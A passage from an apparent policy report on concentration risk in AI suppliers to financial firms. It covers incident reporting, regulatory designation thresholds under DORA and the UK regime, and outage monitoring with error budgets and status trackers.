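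The main objection to a common format is that companies can still leave the important parts blank. Wu found that most status reports already omit the cause. Financial firms using FIRE may not know the cause themselves. A bank can report that Claude stopped working, for example, but may not know that a power line in Memphis was involved. The AI provider would also have to report, but most AI developers are outside financial supervision.

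Speed and accuracy also conflict. Engineers restoring a service should not spend the first hour writing a report, and their first explanation may be wrong. A short notice on the day and a full report some weeks later would meet most of this objection. The full report would need a firm deadline, because public interest in an outage fades much faster than the risk of another.

### Satellite records

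Outsiders can observe some infrastructure without the owner's help. Epoch AI estimates the power and computing capacity of Colossus 1 from satellite images, a model of its cooling equipment, company statements and regulatory filings. It puts the site's capacity at 340 megawatts for computing and traces the construction of three electricity substations. Its sources also include a permit for gas turbines.

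An analyst could use these images to find physical single points of failure, such as two supposedly separate sites fed by the same line, or data centres that depend on one substation. The owner can't easily hide a large building, and the images can show new construction months before the company mentions it.

Satellite images can't show whose requests the machines are processing. Epoch AI's entry names Anthropic as the user because Anthropic announced the deal. Epoch AI assumes that use began on 1 June because the announcement promised access within the month. A satellite that passes every few weeks would also miss an outage of three and a half hours. The method works best for very large sites built for a few customers. It would be much less useful for an ordinary cloud data centre with thousands of tenants, and it can't detect a gateway or a software library.

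A directory that points out a weak power connection could help attackers, although most of Epoch AI's sources for Colossus 1 were already public. To limit that risk, the directory could publish a site's owner, size and main users while giving details of the site's power supply only to the operator and the authorities.

### Confidential reporting to an authority

Providers could instead give an authority their lists of sites and suppliers in confidence. In the invented sector, the authority would discover data centre P from these lists and could warn firm 1, without revealing the address, that A and B are not independent backups. The private comparison method in INDaaS could count the overlaps without giving anyone the full lists, but an authority could also ask how serious each overlap was.

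An authority with these powers could have compared the Memphis power logs for 3 September with Anthropic's records of failed requests and probably answered the main question within days. It could also have asked OpenAI for its traffic figures. This is a large advantage over the other remedies, because the evidence needed to decide between the explanations is in three companies' private records.

Providers would object that the authority's database would become a target. Anyone who stole it would learn which sites' loss would do the most damage. The authority could reduce this risk, but not remove it, by storing the lists separately and keeping only the overlaps in one place. Providers may also worry that their reports would reach competitors through a leak or a court case.

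Customers and researchers have the opposite complaint, because they would have to trust conclusions they could not check. Journalists and readers could find the mistakes about Gemini and the order of the outages because the status pages were public. An error in a secret map could go uncorrected for years. The authority could publish totals, such as the number of large providers that share a site, and let independent auditors inspect a sample of the records.

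Its powers would also be limited to its own country. An American authority could question OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, but a British bank's supervisor would depend on what the American authority agreed to share. The lists would also need frequent updates. Anthropic made or amended several agreements with SpaceX between May and October, and around 30 September it began signing leases for data centres that outside partners will run for it. An annual report filed in June would not have included those sites.

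## Where a concentration threshold should be set

An authority with complete lists of suppliers and sites would still have to decide how much dependence is too much. Suppose it proposed that no more than 40% of a sector's firms may rely on one model provider. In the invented sector, provider A serves exactly 40% and would pass, although one more customer would put it over the limit. The rule would not cover data centre P, which runs the models of 70% of the firms, because P is not a model provider. If the authority applied the 40% limit to the share of a firm's requests that goes to one provider, every firm would need at least three providers, which makes little sense for a firm with one AI application.

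Whether 40% is a sensible threshold also depends on what happens when a supplier crosses it. A hard limit forbids dependence above it. A review trigger requires someone to examine the case, perhaps after an automatic alert. A designation test determines which suppliers come under direct supervision.

These uses call for different numbers because their mistakes have different costs. Suppose an action would remove a danger if there is one. Taking it is worthwhile when:

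chance that the dependence is dangerous > F / (F + M)

The threshold for acting depends on how much harm a missed danger would do and how much work an unnecessary intervention would cause. If a missed danger would lose a sector 2,000 working days and an unnecessary review would take up 20, a review is worthwhile once the chance of danger passes about 1%. If forcing firms to change supplier unnecessarily would take up 1,000 days, the chance has to be above 33%. An authority could therefore reasonably start reviews at a 20% share and forbid nothing until the share was far higher.

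### The European Union's test for critical suppliers

Under DORA, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities can designate a technology supplier as critical and oversee it directly. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* sets out a two-step test for designation. A supplier reaches the second step only if it meets every condition in the first.

| Subject | What a supplier needs to pass the first step |
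|---|---|
| Reach | It supports critical or important functions at 10% or more of the firms in one category, such as banks or insurers, and those firms hold at least 10% of the category's assets |
| Important banks | Its customers include one bank of global importance, three banks of national importance, or one of the latter with an importance score above 3,000 |
| Other important institutions | Its customers include one systemic exchange, clearing house, securities depository or trade repository, or three other systemic firms that are not banks |
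| Difficulty of replacement | For 10% or more of the firms in one category, no other supplier has the capacity to provide the service, or moving it would be highly difficult |

In the second step, the authorities use no percentages. They judge how badly firms would suffer if the service stopped, whether the large institutions that use it depend on one another, how critical the service is to their activities, and whether real alternatives exist. They also consider whether the supplier relies on the same subcontractors as other suppliers. The supplier can respond in writing before they decide.

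The regulation calls the first step a way to "filter the population" of suppliers, and does not base the 10% on any amount of damage. This filter can exclude a dangerous case. If the five large banks that share a specialist fraud model were in the EU, they would make up far less than 10% of its thousands of banks, however large their assets. Unless the supplier had enough customers in another category, the authorities would never assess how much damage its failure would do.

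The authorities assess companies in the same group together, so a supplier cannot avoid qualifying by dividing its contracts among subsidiaries. They also assess subcontractors, so the owner of data centre P could qualify without a direct contract with any financial firm.

To apply the test, the authorities first collected firms' registers of contracts, according to *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), one of the three authorities. The resulting *List of designated CTPPs* (2025), which ESMA published on 18 November 2025, names 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle and the data-centre operators Equinix and InterXion. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) groups the rest under networks, other infrastructure and technology made for financial firms.

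No specialist AI developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is on the list, although three of the cloud companies on it also sell access to AI models. Officials said at a Paris conference on 2 December 2026 that specialist developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but the officials gave no timetable.

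The trade publication A-Team Insight thought the list mostly confirmed what people in capital markets expected, and found it more telling that disruptive incidents had come from companies not on it. This is a fair warning, but it does not prove that the authorities chose badly, because a supplier can have a disruptive incident even if the financial system could withstand losing it.

OpenAI does face supervision in the EU under a different law. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). The law's main threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million. OpenAI must now assess the risks of the search function and pay for independent audits. The number of users was easy to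 compare with the threshold, but it doesn't measure how many banks would stop operating if ChatGPT failed.

### The British test

UK law sets no percentage threshold for concentration. The Treasury may designate a supplier as a critical third party only if, in its opinion, a failure or disruption "could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system" (HM Treasury, 2024). It must consider how much the supplier's services matter to essential activities, and how many firms, and of what type, use them. The regulators usually recommend a supplier and the Treasury decides, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*. The regulators also periodically review whether each designated company still meets the test, and the Treasury can remove the designation.

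The first four companies designated under the UK's critical third parties regime, all cloud providers, came under it on 13 July 2026 (UK government, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*). On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None of the nine is a specialist AI developer. Parliament's Treasury Committee had asked the government to designate major AI and cloud providers before the end of 2026 (Linklaters, *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*).

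Five of the nine suppliers on Britain's list, the four cloud companies and Bloomberg, are also on the EU's. The two very different tests therefore give the same result for the most widely used suppliers, but different results for companies such as Form3, a payment technology company much smaller than Amazon. This may only reflect differences between the British and EU markets, but it could also arise if judgement can identify specialists that a test of market-wide use would miss.

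### Limits from mergers, bank lending and power grids

The best-known HHI thresholds come from competition authorities. In 1982 the US Department of Justice began to classify markets above 1,800 points as highly concentrated. It and the Federal Trade Commission raised the threshold to 2,500 in 2010, then returned it to 1,800 in their *Merger Guidelines* (2023). Under these guidelines, the agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. The companies can try to rebut this presumption, so exceeding the thresholds does not automatically bar a merger.

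An HHI of 1,800 corresponds to about 5.6 equal suppliers. The model providers in the invented sector are already at 3,000, well above that threshold. The agencies would certainly examine a merger of A and B, which would add another 2,400, but they have no merger to examine if the two only share a building.

The threshold's history is also little help in setting one for outages, because the agencies were considering prices and competition when they raised it from 1,800 to 2,500. If suppliers fail independently and equally often, that change allowed 39% more variance in the size of outages.

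The Basel Committee's 2014 large-exposures standard caps a bank's exposure to any one counterparty at 25% of the bank's Tier 1 capital, which is mainly shareholders' money and retained profits. A bank with €10 billion of such capital can have at most €2.5 billion at stake with one company. If the company fails and repays nothing, the bank loses a quarter of its capital and should survive. The limit is 15% for exposures between the world's most important banks, because the failure of one could more easily bring down another.

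The standard also requires banks to add together exposures to borrowers that would probably fail together. Common ownership is one reason to do so, and another can be dependence on the same source of funding when no replacement is available. A supervisor of AI suppliers could copy this rule and count A and B as one supplier because both need P.

The percentage itself is harder to copy from banking. A bank can add up its losses across borrowers because they are all sums of money, but a firm may depend on some applications far more than others. A firm with 20 applications could run just one of them, or 5%, on a particular model and still have to stop operating when that model fails, if that application is the one it cannot do without.

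Electricity operators use the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to keep working within safe limits after the loss of any one component, such as a line or a power station. The rule doesn't limit a power station's share of supply, so a very large one is acceptable if the rest of the system can cover its loss. Operators in continental Europe, for instance, hold reserves for a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts, whatever share of demand that is on the day.

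The rule depends on correctly identifying which losses can happen together and should count as one. On 9 August 2019, after a lightning strike, Britain's grid lost a wind farm, a gas plant and many small generators almost simultaneously. The grid operator held reserves for a loss of 1,000 megawatts but reported losing about 1,900, and about 1.1 million customers lost power. In the invented sector, a planner who treated A and B as separate components would make a similar mistake.

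| Rule | Line | What happens when someone crosses it | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| US merger guidelines | HHI above 1,800 and a rise of more than 100 | The agencies presume harm, and the companies may rebut it | Convention, informed by past cases |
| Large exposures | 25% of Tier 1 capital | The bank must report the breach at once and correct it quickly | A loss that a bank should survive |
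| Grid's N-1 rule | Loss of any one component | The operator must add reserves or change how it runs the grid | No loss beyond safe operating limits |
| DORA | Mostly 10%, with several further conditions | The supplier goes on to a full assessment | Convention, as a filter |
| British regime | None | The Treasury may designate the supplier | The Treasury's opinion about harm |

### Working back from tolerable harm

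A concentration threshold can be set by convention, without a theory of how concentration causes damage. People agree on a round number, apply it to everyone and adjust it if the results look wrong. The alternative is to decide how much harm a firm or sector could bear, then work out what level of concentration would cause it.

Suppose the supervisor of the invented sector decides that no more than half of the five critical applications may stop at the same time. Data centre P carries four of them (80%) and breaches the limit, as do provider B (60%) and gateway G (100%). Provider A is the largest provider but carries only one critical application (20%), so it stays within the limit.

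The result changes if the supervisor takes recovery into account. After eight hours, the longest outage the firms can tolerate, only P would still have more than half of the critical applications down.

| Component | More than 40% of firms? | More than half of critical applications at first? | More than half after 8 hours? | Meets DORA's 10% conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway G | Yes | Yes | No | No |
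| Data centre P | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Provider A | No | No | No | No |
| Provider B | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Provider C | No | No | No | Yes |
| Data centre Q | No | No | No | Yes |

The last column treats the ten firms as one category and a three-week move as "highly difficult", and leaves out the conditions about important institutions. Because each firm is 10% of this small sector, one critical customer that cannot move easily is enough to bring C and Q into the second step. The gateway has a 50% share of critical users but does not meet the DORA test, because every firm can bypass it within an hour.

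P breaches every threshold in the table, so the supervisor can act on it without deciding which threshold is best. The choice matters for B, which is a problem in the first few hours of an outage and a much smaller one afterwards.

Half is still an arbitrary figure until someone gives a reason for it. One reason could be the capacity of the firms that keep working. If a share L of the sector's work stops and the remaining firms can each take on a fraction h more than usual, they can cover the loss only if:

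L ≤ h / (1 + h)

If a sector lost half its capacity, the remaining organizations would have to double their work to cover the loss. If they could take on only a quarter more, the sector could cover a loss of no more than 20%. Payment companies might be able to test how much extra work they can take on, but hospitals would find it much harder to take one another's patients.

The supervisor also has to allow for backups. If a fraction f of a provider's critical customers could not switch in time, the provider's largest tolerable share of critical work is L / f. With L at 20% and f at one half, this gives 40%, which justifies the limit at the start of the section, but only for those values. The limit would fall to 20% if no customer had a working backup, and would rise to 100%, allowing even a monopoly, if only one in five lacked one.

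Deriving a limit therefore requires information about criticality and replacement that supervisors seldom collect. The value of f also depends on the type of failure, since switching from B to A does not help after a fire at P. The calculation leaves out probability, so it treats a building that floods every year the same as one that has never had a fault. Leaving out probability is defensible where the harm would be unbearable, and the large-exposures standard does the same by applying one limit to both strong and weak companies. For smaller harms, the calculation should include the likelihood of failure.

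### Fixed numbers and judgement

The main argument for fixed thresholds is that everyone knows them in advance. If the threshold is 10%, a supplier at 9% can prepare for supervision. Officials do not have to explain to a powerful company why it exceeds the threshold and a competitor does not, and the company cannot argue that it belongs below it. Fixed thresholds also keep supervisors from getting used to a problem, since a dependence of 45% can look ordinary to someone who saw 44% last year and 42% the year before.

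Those who favour judgement over a fixed number reply that the number too often measures the wrong thing. It would miss a model that five large banks depend on for fraud checks, and might catch a supplier of meeting notes. The British Treasury can consider the service itself, which is an advantage in a market where products change every few months. But the words "could threaten" leave room for delay, and the government has said it expects the number of designated companies to stay small. If AI developers, card processors and cloud companies all became critical, that expectation could influence decisions about designation, which should depend only on the risk.

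Numerical thresholds also shift over time, as they have in the merger guidelines, but those changes were made in published documents that critics could compare. An authority that relies on judgement would have to publish its reasons for each designation, and for each serious candidate it rejected, to make the same comparison possible.

The stronger case is for using numbers to trigger a review and judgement to decide its outcome. DORA comes close to this, but a supplier at 9.9% in every category never reaches the second-step review, however dangerous it looks. Letting the authorities add such a supplier, with published reasons, would keep the 10% line clear while removing its worst effect.

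#### Gaming the line

Firms can't easily dispute a numerical limit, but they may easily meet it by manipulating what is counted. Suppose a firm sends 60 of every 100 requests to provider A and must not exceed 40%. It could send 50 meaningless requests to other providers, so that A received 60 out of 150, exactly 40%, without changing any of its real work. Counting only requests that support critical services would prevent this but encourage firms to reclassify critical applications as ordinary. If firm 1 did this with its one critical application, A's share of critical users would fall from 10% of the sector to zero.

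Sales through intermediaries can hide dependence even when nobody intends to cheat. A bank that buys a model through a cloud platform may record the cloud company but not the developer. The EU's rules allow the authorities to assess that developer only if its name appears in a register or in other data they hold. Tests of what stops working when a supplier is unavailable are harder to manipulate, because a backup that exists only on paper would fail them.

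#### Errors near the line

Small reporting errors matter most when a supplier is close to a threshold. Suppose a category has 1,000 firms, and 95 of them depend on a supplier for a critical function. The true share is 9.5%, which is below the EU's threshold. If 5% of those 95 firms forget to list the supplier and 2% of the other 905 list it by mistake, about 108 firms will list it, and the supplier will wrongly exceed the threshold with a share of 10.8%. Errors in the opposite direction would make a supplier with a true share of 10.5% appear to be below the threshold.

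Old data has a similar effect. The European Commission allows the authorities to use data from up to 31 December of the year before an assessment, or more recent data if they have it. A year makes little difference for a telecoms company, but a model provider may have doubled its customers in that time.

An authority can reduce these problems by checking registers by hand when a supplier's share is between, say, 8% and 12%. It can also set separate thresholds for entry and exit. If a supplier came under supervision at 10% and left only below 8%, one customer's decision would not move it in and out every year. The drawback is that two suppliers with a 9% share could be under different rules because one had previously reached 10%.

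#### Firms with no alternative

A hard limit causes the most trouble where customers have no other supplier. With Nvidia supplying over 90% of graphics processing units, a 40% cap on any one chip maker would mostly force customers to go without chips. An AI user also cannot sell its dependence to another firm the way a bank over its lending limit can sell a loan. Even where an alternative exists, switching takes time. Firm 8 needs three weeks to adapt its application from C to another model, so an order to leave C tomorrow would cause the outage that the limit was meant to prevent.

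DORA treats the lack of an alternative as a reason to supervise the supplier, which is more practical than forbidding customers to use it. But supervision does not give firm 8 a backup, and firms remain responsible for their own plans under both the EU and British regimes. A supervisor could limit how much service firm 8 may lose instead of limiting its share with C. To meet that limit, the firm would have to either show that its staff could do the essential work by hand for three weeks or keep a version of the application that already worked with another model.

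## Dashboards and automatic alerts

A limit on concentration is useful only if somebody notices when a supplier exceeds it. In a sector of ten firms, a few phone calls would be enough, but a supervisor of several hundred banks needs software that recalculates the measures and sends an alert when a supplier exceeds the limit. A dashboard displays the same measures for anyone who checks it.

How much warning a firm gets from automatic monitoring depends mostly on what the software measures and how old its data is. The firm may have months to prepare for a failure, or may only learn a few minutes sooner that one has begun.

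### How a monitor works

The software first collects records from several places, because no single source is complete.

| Record | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Direct suppliers, and sometimes their subcontractors and sites | Services used without a contract |
| Gateway logs | Requests, errors and response times for each model | Requests that bypass the gateway, and where the model runs |
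| Bills | Services that somebody bought but never registered | Free services, and what a service is for |
| Software inventories | Models and libraries inside each application | Accounts, quotas and other conditions of live use |
| Status feeds | Faults that providers announce | Faults they do not announce, and usually the cause |

The next step, matching the names in these records to owners and sites, is difficult. The supply chain map by Cen and colleagues began with 15,406 names, which merging and filtering reduced to 4,520 organisations. A person should review doubtful matches, because a monitor will understate a supplier's share if it fails to merge two of that supplier's names, and will raise a false alarm if it merges unrelated suppliers.

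The software then calculates each measure layer by layer, compares it with its limits and notifies someone if necessary. In outline:

```
every day, and whenever a contract or hosting site changes:
    collect the latest records
    for each supplier name in the records:
        find its owner and its site
        if the match is doubtful, ask a person
    for each layer (model provider, site, gateway):
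        for each supplier or site in that layer:
            share = firms that depend on it / all firms
            if share >= red level and no alert is open:
                open an alert and notify the person responsible
            if share < clearing level and an alert is open:
                close the alert
    save the shares, the age of the data and any decision
```

The person responsible should be a named employee with a deputy, since people who share a mailbox can each assume that someone else is handling the message. That employee may decide to accept the concentration, for instance because moving would cost more than the likely outage. The record should then give the reason and a review date. Without a review date, a risk accepted for three months can easily remain accepted for years.

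Error rates and response times change in seconds, while market shares, ownership and hosting sites change over months. A monthly check of error rates would miss nearly every outage, and recalculating market shares every minute would keep producing the same result.

### Error budgets for fast signals

Sending an alert whenever the recent error rate exceeds the limit gives a fast signal but can produce many unnecessary alerts. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter from its handbook for engineers, gives an example with a target of 99.9% success and a check every ten minutes. An engineer could get 144 alerts a day, ignore them all and still meet the monthly target. Averaging the error rate over 36 hours removes most of these alerts, but after a total outage the alert stays on for another day and a half.

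Google's solution starts with a service level objective (SLO), which is a target for how often a service should work. The error budget is the amount of failure the target allows. If firm 1 in the invented sector sends 600,000 requests over 30 days and wants 99.5% of them to succeed, its error budget is 3,000 failed requests. This target is realistic because the firm's fault tree gave an expected downtime of about 0.30%. With a 99.9% target, the firm's failures would average three times its budget.

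The burn rate measures how fast a fault is using up the budget:

burn rate = current error rate / error rate that the target allows

At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts 30 days. If 7.2% of firm 1's requests fail, the burn rate is 7.2 / 0.5, or 14.4, and the budget runs out in about two days. Since 30 days contain 720 hours, one hour at this rate uses 14.4 / 720, or 2%, of the month's budget.

An alert goes off only when the burn rate is too high over both a long window and a short one. The table applies Google's suggested starting values to firm 1. Splunk's *Burn rate alerts*, the instructions for a commercial monitoring product, gives the same values for the first two rows.

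| Long window | Short window | Budget used | Burn rate | Firm 1's error rate | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 2% | 14.4 | 7.2% | Call an engineer now |
| 6 hours | 30 minutes | 5% | 6 | 3% | Call an engineer now |
| 3 days | 6 hours | 10% | 1 | 0.5% | Open a task for the next working day |

Suppose traffic is steady and every request fails from 9:00 to 9:30. The five-minute error rate passes the 7.2% limit within half a minute, but the alert doesn't page the engineer until the hourly rate also passes it, just after 9:04. The alert ends just before 9:35, when the five-minute rate falls back below the limit. With the hourly window alone, it would have continued until about 10:26. The outage used 14% of the month's error budget.

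A milder fault takes longer to detect. If 4% of requests fail, the first alert never goes off, and the second goes off after four and a half hours, when the fault has used 5% of the budget.

These rules work poorly for services that receive few requests. If firm 1 sends only ten requests an hour at night, one failure makes the hourly error rate 10%, which is enough to wake an engineer. Google suggests sending artificial requests to increase the volume, or monitoring several small services together if they could fail from the same cause. But artificial requests can keep succeeding while real ones fail, and a combined error rate can hide the complete failure of one small service.

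The monitor also has to detect errors correctly. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) examined companies that run the same open-weight models for customers and found that some returned error messages with the standard web code for success. A gateway that logged only the codes would count these requests as successful. Slow responses were also concentrated in particular combinations of provider and model, so an average for the whole provider could hide a model that was almost unusable.

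### Amber, red and the move from Q to P

For signals that change slowly, a supervisor can set an amber level that prompts a closer look and a red level that requires a decision. In the invented sector, the supervisor rates a site amber when 60% of firms depend on it and red when 75% do. Data centre P is amber because 70% of firms depend on it.

Model provider C now moves from data centre Q to P. No firm changes its provider.

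| Measure | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Provider HHI | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Largest provider's share | 40% | 40% |
| Site HHI | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Firms that depend on P | 70% | 90% |
| Critical applications that depend on P | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

A dashboard of sites would turn red because P's share has risen from 70% to 90%, above the 75% threshold, while a dashboard of model providers would show no change. A fire at P would now stop every critical application in the sector.

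As with entering and leaving supervision, the threshold for clearing an alert should be lower than the threshold for raising it. If the supervisor cleared the alert only below 65%, P would stay red until three firms had left.

The supervisor could also learn of the move before it happens. If C signs its hosting contract on 1 March and moves on 1 June, an alert triggered by the contract gives everyone three months to object or prepare. C's customers could, for example, ask it to keep a working copy in Q. A yearly survey of the position on 31 December would reveal the move seven months after it happened, plus the time the authority takes to process the answers.

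Other events that should trigger a recalculation include a merger, a new subcontractor and notice to end a lease. Some of these events have dates that are known in advance. For example, a customer's monitor could raise an amber alert in December 2026 because, from January 2027, either Anthropic or SpaceX can give 90 days' notice to end one of their agreements. The customer should then check its plans while it still has at least 90 days, but the alert would not mean that either company intended to leave.

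### Maps and databases of dependencies

The supply chain map at aisupplychains.org, which Cen and colleagues built from public documents, is the closest thing to a public dashboard for slow signals. Their software runs automatically at regular intervals, starting each search from the date of the last successful one. Visitors can search by company, keyword and period. If the researchers add a company to the list of starting points, the software searches for documents about it going back to November 2022.

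An analyst could use the map to notice a newly announced deal between a cloud company and a model developer. However, the map records a relationship's status on the date of the document, so a contract that ended in June may still be listed as established if nobody reported its end. Documents also conflict. In February 2026, one reported a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, while another reported that Nvidia was close to a deal for about $20 billion. If software sent an alert after every such article, the alerts would reflect news coverage as much as dependence.

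Nobody seems to have independently tested how many important relationships the map leaves out or how long new ones take to appear. The map also rarely shows individual buildings, so it probably wouldn't show C's move unless one of the companies announced it.

Cyber insurers have a reason to track shared suppliers, since one cloud outage can bring claims from many customers at once. Modelling companies such as CyberCube sell them databases showing which firms use which technology suppliers, compiled partly from evidence visible on the internet. An insurer can combine these with its own policy records to estimate what an outage would cost. Its monitoring can cover more sectors than a financial supervisor's because its customers may include hospitals, shops and factories.

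Outsiders cannot check this work because the databases are private and there appears to be no public evaluation of how well they cover AI services. Traces on the internet are much better at revealing a company's web host than the model behind an internal claims assistant. Insurance for lost business usually pays only after an outage has lasted several hours, so a record of claims would leave out most AI outages, which are typically shorter.

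### Outage trackers and status pages

Public outage trackers monitor fast-changing signals through user complaints, providers' own status pages, or both. Downdetector, for example, collects user reports in 15-minute intervals and declares a failure when they rise rapidly above their usual level, according to *Characterizing User and Provider Reported Cloud Failures* (2021).

Trackers that count complaints can report an outage before the provider does. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?* lists how long OpenAI took to acknowledge three outages in the summer of 2026.

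| Outage | First user reports (UTC) | Peak in reports | OpenAI's acknowledgement | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 July | 14:23 | 14:45 | 14:51 | 28 minutes |
| 25 July | 09:04 | 09:35 | 09:19 | 15 minutes |
| 20 August | 23:57 | 00:10 | 00:36 | 39 minutes |

In August, the acknowledgement came 15 minutes after the complaints had stopped. But these delays overstate how much earlier the tracker detects an outage, because it can identify the first complaint only in hindsight. During the outages of 3 September, Outage.Report dated the first complaints about ChatGPT to 7:42 a.m. Pacific time but did not detect an outage until 7:55. OpenAI posted its first notice at 7:58, three minutes after the tracker detected the outage.

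The best independent comparison of user reports with official status pages covers older services. Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues (2025) found in *Cloud Uptime Archive* that user reports coincided with four of the five major failures announced by the software-hosting site GitHub, but with only two of the four announced by Amazon Web Services. Many minor failures on the status pages had no matching user reports. The researchers warn that companies rarely publish all their failures, so even a perfect match would not show that either record was complete.

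The result for Amazon may be weaker because people whose chatbot stops working complain about the chatbot, not about the cloud platform or data center behind it. If so, complaint trackers are least useful for the layers where competing services are most likely to share a supplier.

Complaints also depend on people being awake. On 13 July 2020, GitHub's engineers began investigating a major failure at 4:06 UTC and had found its cause by 5:53. Talluri and colleagues report that nobody complained at first because it was early morning in Europe and late evening in the United States. An automated application that ran overnight would have failed without appearing in the tracker's figures. There seems to be no comparable independent test of trackers for AI services.

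Trackers that read status pages have different weaknesses. NoCrash, which sells monitoring to small businesses, checks Anthropic's status page every minute, but admits in *Claude / Anthropic outage on September 3, 2026* (2026) that it cannot detect an outage before Anthropic announces it. Alerts from three such services are also no better evidence of an outage than an alert from one, because they all come from the same source.

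Official notices also cover problems other than outages. On 1 December 2026, OpenAI reported errors affecting customers who were trying to view their usage figures. IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 1 December 2026* (2026) lists this as 46 minutes of problems with ChatGPT, because the tracker opens an incident whenever OpenAI posts one and closes it after 15 normal minutes.

A more serious case began on 17 November with a delay in OpenAI's cost reports. The incident stayed open for 23 hours and 29 minutes, and more than 18 hours into it, OpenAI announced errors in ChatGPT conversations for users of its Free and Go plans. IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 17 November 2026* (2026) lists these errors as a later entry in the same incident, so a firm whose software reacted only to new incidents would have missed them. Separate alerts for billing pages and for conversations would solve both problems.

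Some companies also try to infer a shared cause from the notices. StatusGator's *GitHub outage on April 23, 2026* describes how the company sorted notices during an incident at AWS. It treated a connection as confirmed if a provider's notice mentioned AWS or one of its services or locations, and as likely if the notice mentioned only an unnamed upstream supplier. This is a sensible way to list companies to question, but the unnamed supplier may not be AWS. IncidentHub's guide *Cloud Outage Monitoring* claims that downstream companies often copy the supplier's message hours later or never name the supplier. IncidentHub sells a competing product, but its claim fits Wu's finding that most status reports give no cause.

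### Gateway logs and outside probes

A firm's own gateway gives it the most direct record of how much it uses each model and whether requests succeed. If 60% of requests for critical work go to provider B, the firm can see that the same day, without waiting for a survey. It can also find unregistered models by comparing the gateway's log with its register of contracts.

The log usually shows the address the gateway sent a request to, but that address may not reveal the building where the model ran. C's customers would therefore see no change after the move to P, except perhaps slightly different response times. The log also omits employees' use of public chatbots in a browser. Several companies sell gateways with dashboards, but no independent study seems to have tested them as a way to measure concentration.

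Outsiders can detect some changes that a provider has not announced. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and some providers return these probabilities with the answer. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes sending tiny requests every hour to 189 model services from ten providers. A lasting shift in the probabilities suggested that the provider had changed the model or how the model was run.

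Six of the providers accounted for 36 likely changes over more than four months, or a little over one per service per year. At one developer's prices, checking a service every hour would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two earlier methods. A firm worried about silent degradation could use the probe to decide when to repeat its tests of known cases. The probe does not show whether the answers have become worse, and it works only where the provider supplies the probabilities.

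### How often authorities collect data

Official monitoring is much slower than any of these tools. In the Financial Stability Board's survey in early 2025, fewer than half of the authorities collected monitoring data on AI every year, and none did so more often. According to the same report, some authorities had regular "annual or biannual" reporting, which is consistent with the survey only if "biannual" means every two years, as in Britain, where the Bank of England and the FCA published surveys in 2022, 2024 and 2026. The Board's figures are nearly two years old, and most of the authorities were planning to expand their data collection.

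The Board itself warns that snapshots can quickly become outdated. It points to one much more frequent source, a US Census Bureau survey of American businesses published every two weeks. The survey records whether a firm uses AI to produce goods or services, or plans to within six months, but not which suppliers the firm depends on. If AI use rose rapidly and every new user signed up with the same provider, the survey could show the rise but not the concentration.

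Monthly surveys would cost both authorities and firms money, firms might answer a voluntary questionnaire less carefully if it came that often, and most answers would not change from month to month. It would be better to keep the full survey annual and require large providers to send a short notice whenever they change their main site or supplier. In the invented sector, one notice from C would have been more useful than twelve monthly surveys of the ten firms, because none of the firms would have known about P.

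### Does automation add warning or only speed?

An alert about an outage comes after the outage has begun, so it can only help the firm respond sooner. How much this helps depends on how long the firm can go without the service. Firm 1 can tolerate eight hours without its application and needs two to switch between A and B, so noticing an outage an hour late matters little. For a bank that can manage without fraud checks for only one hour, the same delay would leave no time to respond.

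Alerts are too slow to protect the highest availability targets. A service that aims for 99.999% availability has an error budget of 26 seconds a month, as Google points out, and a total outage would use that up before most monitoring systems could deliver an alert. Only a design that makes such outages very unlikely can meet that target.

Concentration is different because it exists before anything fails, so the alert about P could come months or years before a fire. Somebody first had to report that C was moving, and the duty to report such changes contributes at least as much to the warning as the software does. A clerk with a spreadsheet could have done the same calculation in a minute, but no clerk can recheck thousands of dependencies every time one of them changes, as automated software can.

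If C kept its move secret, the dashboard would keep showing 70% for P, with today's date beside it. This could be worse than having no dashboard, because a supervisor who knows the last survey is two years old will at least be suspicious of it. A dashboard should therefore show the age of the oldest important record behind each figure, and the software should raise an alert when a provider has not confirmed its sites for, say, six months.

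Firms can lose access to an AI model without any technical warning. In TechRadar's *AI vendor dependency is becoming a resilience risk* (2026), Ben Lipczynski, a director at the software support company Origina, discusses the loss of access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in a dispute involving export controls. He writes that many organisations found that one outside decision had removed something essential seemingly overnight. Error rates would have been normal until the decision. Monitoring slow signals could have shown a firm in advance how much of its work depended on those models, but not when it would lose them.

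#### False alarms

Even a fairly accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms, because real failures are rare. For example, a firm that checks 40 suppliers every hour makes 960 checks a day. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the firm will get nearly ten false alarms a day. If real failures happen once every two days and the monitor catches 95% of them, the firm will get about one correct alert every two days, so only about one alert in 20 will be real. After a few weeks, many people would stop reading the alerts, which is known as alert fatigue.

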